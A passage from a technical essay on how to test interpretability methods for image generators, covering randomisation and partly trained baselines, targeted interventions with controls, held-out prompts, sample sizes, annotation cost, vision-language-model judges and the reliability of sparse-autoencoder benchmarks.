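The comparison needs a suitable measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a model's built-in maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests that almost nothing had changed. But the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. A small example shows why the two measures can disagree. Take two maps with four cells each, (1.2, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1.2). The highest cell has moved from one end to the other, but the cosine similarity is

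$$\frac{1.2+1+1+1.2}{1.2^2+1+1+1}=\frac{4.4}{4.44}\approx 0.99$$

because the cells' shared background value dominates it.

Image generators pose another problem because an untrained generator produces only noise, with no dog in it. The tester can instead save the trained generator's unfinished picture at each step and pass these pictures through a copy of the generator with random weights. Any outline of the dog in the resulting maps must then come from the unfinished pictures or from the network's structure.

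*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found responses to social scenes in a dead fish. It suggests further controls, such as randomising one block or using a partly trained model. A useful control for DAAM would be to randomise only the layers that connect words with patches. If its map for "dog" stayed the same, the map would not depend on the learned connection between the word and the picture.

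DAO would need a stricter control than shuffled activations, which only show that DAO uses information about the particular picture. An untrained network also passes on information about its input, and a language model might learn to extract it. Training a second oracle on the activations of an untrained generator would show how much of DAO's accuracy depends on what the generator learned. This would be slow but feasible, since each DAO took about nine days to train on one graphics processor.

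For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a completely untrained network is too easy to beat. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses partly trained baselines. In one, the encoder was fixed at random values, so random weights determined what activated each latent. In another, the decoder's directions had to stay close to their random starting points, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. On language models, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at predicting concepts from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing.

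Even at a cosine of 0.8, the part of the direction that training can change may have a length of up to 0.6, so the results don't show that random latents are as good as learned ones. But they do show that a score of 0.90 is weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's own concepts. The same may not hold for image generators, but the baselines are easy to add.

A query-blind baseline is simpler. The tester runs a segmentation model on the finished picture, marks every object it finds, and uses the same map for every word. When the picture has two objects of equal size, this map has an average IoU of 0.5, so a method that scores 0.55 makes very little use of the word. For written explanations, a language model given only the prompt provides a similar baseline.

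### Changing one object

When testers intervene on one object, they should also measure what happens to the others. For example, if the explanation is that a latent controls the dog's color in an image of a dog and a cat, the tester changes that latent and checks the color of both animals.

Suppose the dog turns brown in 80 of 100 pictures, and the cat also turns brown in 50 of those 80. Only the other 30 support the claim that the latent controls the dog's color in particular. The 50 in which both animals turn brown suggest a latent for brown fur in general. RIEBench's whole-picture measures can't distinguish these cases well, and neither can a limit on DreamSim, which restricts how much the picture changes but not where.

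D-Scope restricts each edit to a masked region. The harder version changes the component everywhere and checks whether only the dog responds.

The same test needs controls of equal size, such as a random latent and a latent linked to a different property. Yamamoto and colleagues used both kinds in their door experiment, and the controls showed that the right components had only a small advantage.

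A lack of change is harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behavior, so another may take over when the tester disables one. Changing components in groups helps. When Yamamoto and colleagues replaced the four highest-ranked components with those from another picture, the target attribute switched in 56% of cases, and replacing the top 32 raised this to 86%.

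### New words and new combinations

Some explanation methods learn from examples, and a test on similar examples can't show whether they learned a general rule. The tester should therefore withhold some words and combinations from the method's training and tuning.

Twenty animals and 10 colors make 200 pairs. Withholding two animals and one color leaves 18 × 9 = 162 pairs. If the tester also withholds 16 of these, the method learns from the remaining 146. It might do well on the withheld pair "white dog" after training on "white cat" and "black dog", but fail on purple, the withheld color. The first result would suggest that it can recombine animals and colors from its training data, and the second that its vocabulary is effectively closed.

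This requirement concerns only what the explanation method has seen. The generator itself may have seen thousands of purple dogs.

Removing identical prompts is a start. *UniEvo-VL*, a paper on training generators, also checks for prompts that become identical after normalisation. But neither check would catch "a dog on a couch" and "a dog on a sofa", so the tester needs to separate the prompts by their objects and attributes.

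### Predicting the generator's failures

An explanation should help people predict what they have not seen. Leavitt and Morcos argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition about individual examples and should test clear hypotheses that could be wrong. To test an explanation of an image generator, a tester could use it to write down which new prompts will fail, and how, before looking at the images. This catches explanations that sound convincing only once the result is known.

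*Diffusion Probe* (2026) offers some precedent for such predictions. It uses early cross-attention maps to predict the quality of the finished picture. Maps for objects that the model draws well tend to become compact early, while maps for other objects tend to spread out or keep shifting.

However, some failures are easy to predict without an explanation. Suppose half of the test prompts involve counting and fail 70% of the time, while the other half ask for one object and fail 10% of the time. Someone who always predicts failure for counting and success for single objects is right 80% of the time. Predictions based on an explanation therefore have to be right more than 80% of the time, not just more than 50%, or identify which counting prompts will fail.

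Even a good prediction doesn't identify the cause. As with DAAM's overlapping maps for similar nouns, the tester still needs an intervention for that.

### An example with numbers

The number of prompts determines how small a difference the test can detect. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a 95% interval of plus or minus $w$ requires about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{w}\right)^2$$

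prompts. As an illustration, with $\sigma=0.25$ and $w=0.05$, this gives $9.8^2$, or about 96 prompts per condition. The actual standard deviation would have to come from a pilot study. Here is one possible set of eight conditions:

| Condition | Example | Possible source of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One object | "a dog" | GenEval |
| Two unlike objects | "a dog and a piano" | GenEval |
| Two similar objects | "a dog and a fox" | New pairs |
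| Two objects with colors | "a black dog and a white cat" | GenEval, T2I-CompBench++ |
| Position | "a dog to the left of a cat" | GenEval, T2I-CompBench++ |
| Count | "three dogs and two cats" | DynEval |
| Unusual size | "a cat larger than a car" | DynEval |
| Many elements | "two black dogs behind a white cat on a red sofa" | GenEval 2 |

Eight conditions with 96 prompts each require 768 pictures. If only 60% of pictures contain everything the prompt asked for, the tester needs 160 prompts per condition to get 96 complete pictures, or 1,280 pictures in total. The tester can still use the incomplete pictures to test whether the explanation detects or predicts the failure.

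By the same formula, GenEval 2's 100 prompts per level are just enough. DynEval has 1,000 prompts, or about 24 per category, which gives an interval of plus or minus 0.10. Generating four pictures from each of 24 prompts doesn't fully solve this, because pictures from the same prompt tend to be similar.

Comparing two methods takes more prompts than measuring one. If their scores were independent, an equally narrow interval for the difference would need about 192 prompts per condition. Running both methods on the same pictures usually reduces this number, because a difficult picture tends to lower both scores.

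### Cost and circular judging

The human work in the example is manageable, at about 83 hours. If three people each spend 30 seconds checking every one of the 1,280 pictures, that takes 32 hours. Outlining two objects in each of 768 pictures, at two minutes per outline, takes another 51 hours. The times per check and per outline are guesses, but the total is modest compared with the work of collecting the 20,000 human annotations in ImagenWorld. The tester can also reduce the work by starting with the absent words and the query-blind baseline, and running the interventions only on methods that pass.

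Using a vision-language model as the judge would save those hours, but it makes the test circular if the same model, or a similar one, also wrote the questions or helped to produce the explanation. In ImagenWorld, such judges ranked pictures much as people did, with a pairwise accuracy of up to 0.79, but were worse at identifying what was wrong with a picture, which is mostly what a test of explanations needs.

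A partial solution is to have people check a random sample and use it to correct the judge. Suppose the sample shows that the judge recognises 95% of the zebras that are present and reports one in 10% of the pictures without any. If it reports zebras in 60% of all pictures, the true share is

$$\frac{0.60-0.10}{0.95-0.10}\approx 0.59$$

The overall share is almost right, but the judge is wrong about roughly 7% of the individual pictures. Explanations for those pictures would get the wrong score, so people should at least check the pictures where the judge and the explanation disagree.

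### Separating the generator's errors from the explanation's

Another objection is that a test with difficult prompts will count the generator's mistakes against the explanations. Excluding those mistakes avoids this, but it also removes the best evidence of whether an explanation reflects the picture or only the prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for a white cat and the generator draws a black one. An oracle that answers "black" has picked up something about the picture, while one that answers "white" may only have recovered the prompt. If the generator had drawn a white cat, both oracles would have answered "white".

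But the answer "white" could be right, because the activations at step 6 may still indicate a white cat and the color may change only later. The tester can ask the same question at later steps to see when the answer changes. The tester can then replace the step-6 activations with those from a run that produced a white cat to see whether the color was already decided by that step.

Conversely, Yamamoto and colleagues note that when DAO answers incorrectly, the information may be missing from the activations or DAO may be unable to extract it. Training a simple classifier for cat color on the same activations would help distinguish these cases. If the classifier succeeds where DAO fails, the activations contained the information.

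### Noisy benchmarks

A test with more parts can also go wrong in more ways. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models, and found that two of them failed badly.

One of the two, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), resembles the test with the dog and the cat. It switches off the latents linked to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes. The other, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all doctors are male. It then measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents linked to gender are switched off.

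Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. For TPP with 50 latents switched off, the mean score was 0.094, and two single scores had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. Comparing two SAEs by scoring each once would therefore mostly have measured noise. With 500 latents switched off, the scores on both measures fell during training, as if untrained SAEs were better.

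Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features and built a perfect one directly from those features. The perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones. At its usual setting, TPP had essentially no correlation with how well the SAEs recovered the true features.

The most reliable measure, sae-probes, checks how well a few latents predict a labelled concept. A difference of only 0.004 to 0.008 between two single scores was enough to be reliable. Chanin attributes this reliability partly to the measure's 113 datasets, compared with five in an older version. Even so, it was poor at distinguishing SAEs of the same type with slightly different settings.

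These results come from language models, so the exact figures don't apply to image generators, but they are a good reason to check the test before using it to rank explanations. For the intervention on the dog, someone could recolor only the dog in a few pictures by hand. These pictures should get the highest score, while untouched pictures and pictures in which both animals have changed color should score low. If the scores don't follow this pattern, the measure needs fixing. Repeating the whole test with new noise and a new sample of prompts would show how much the scores vary by chance, and therefore which differences between explanation methods are large enough to report.
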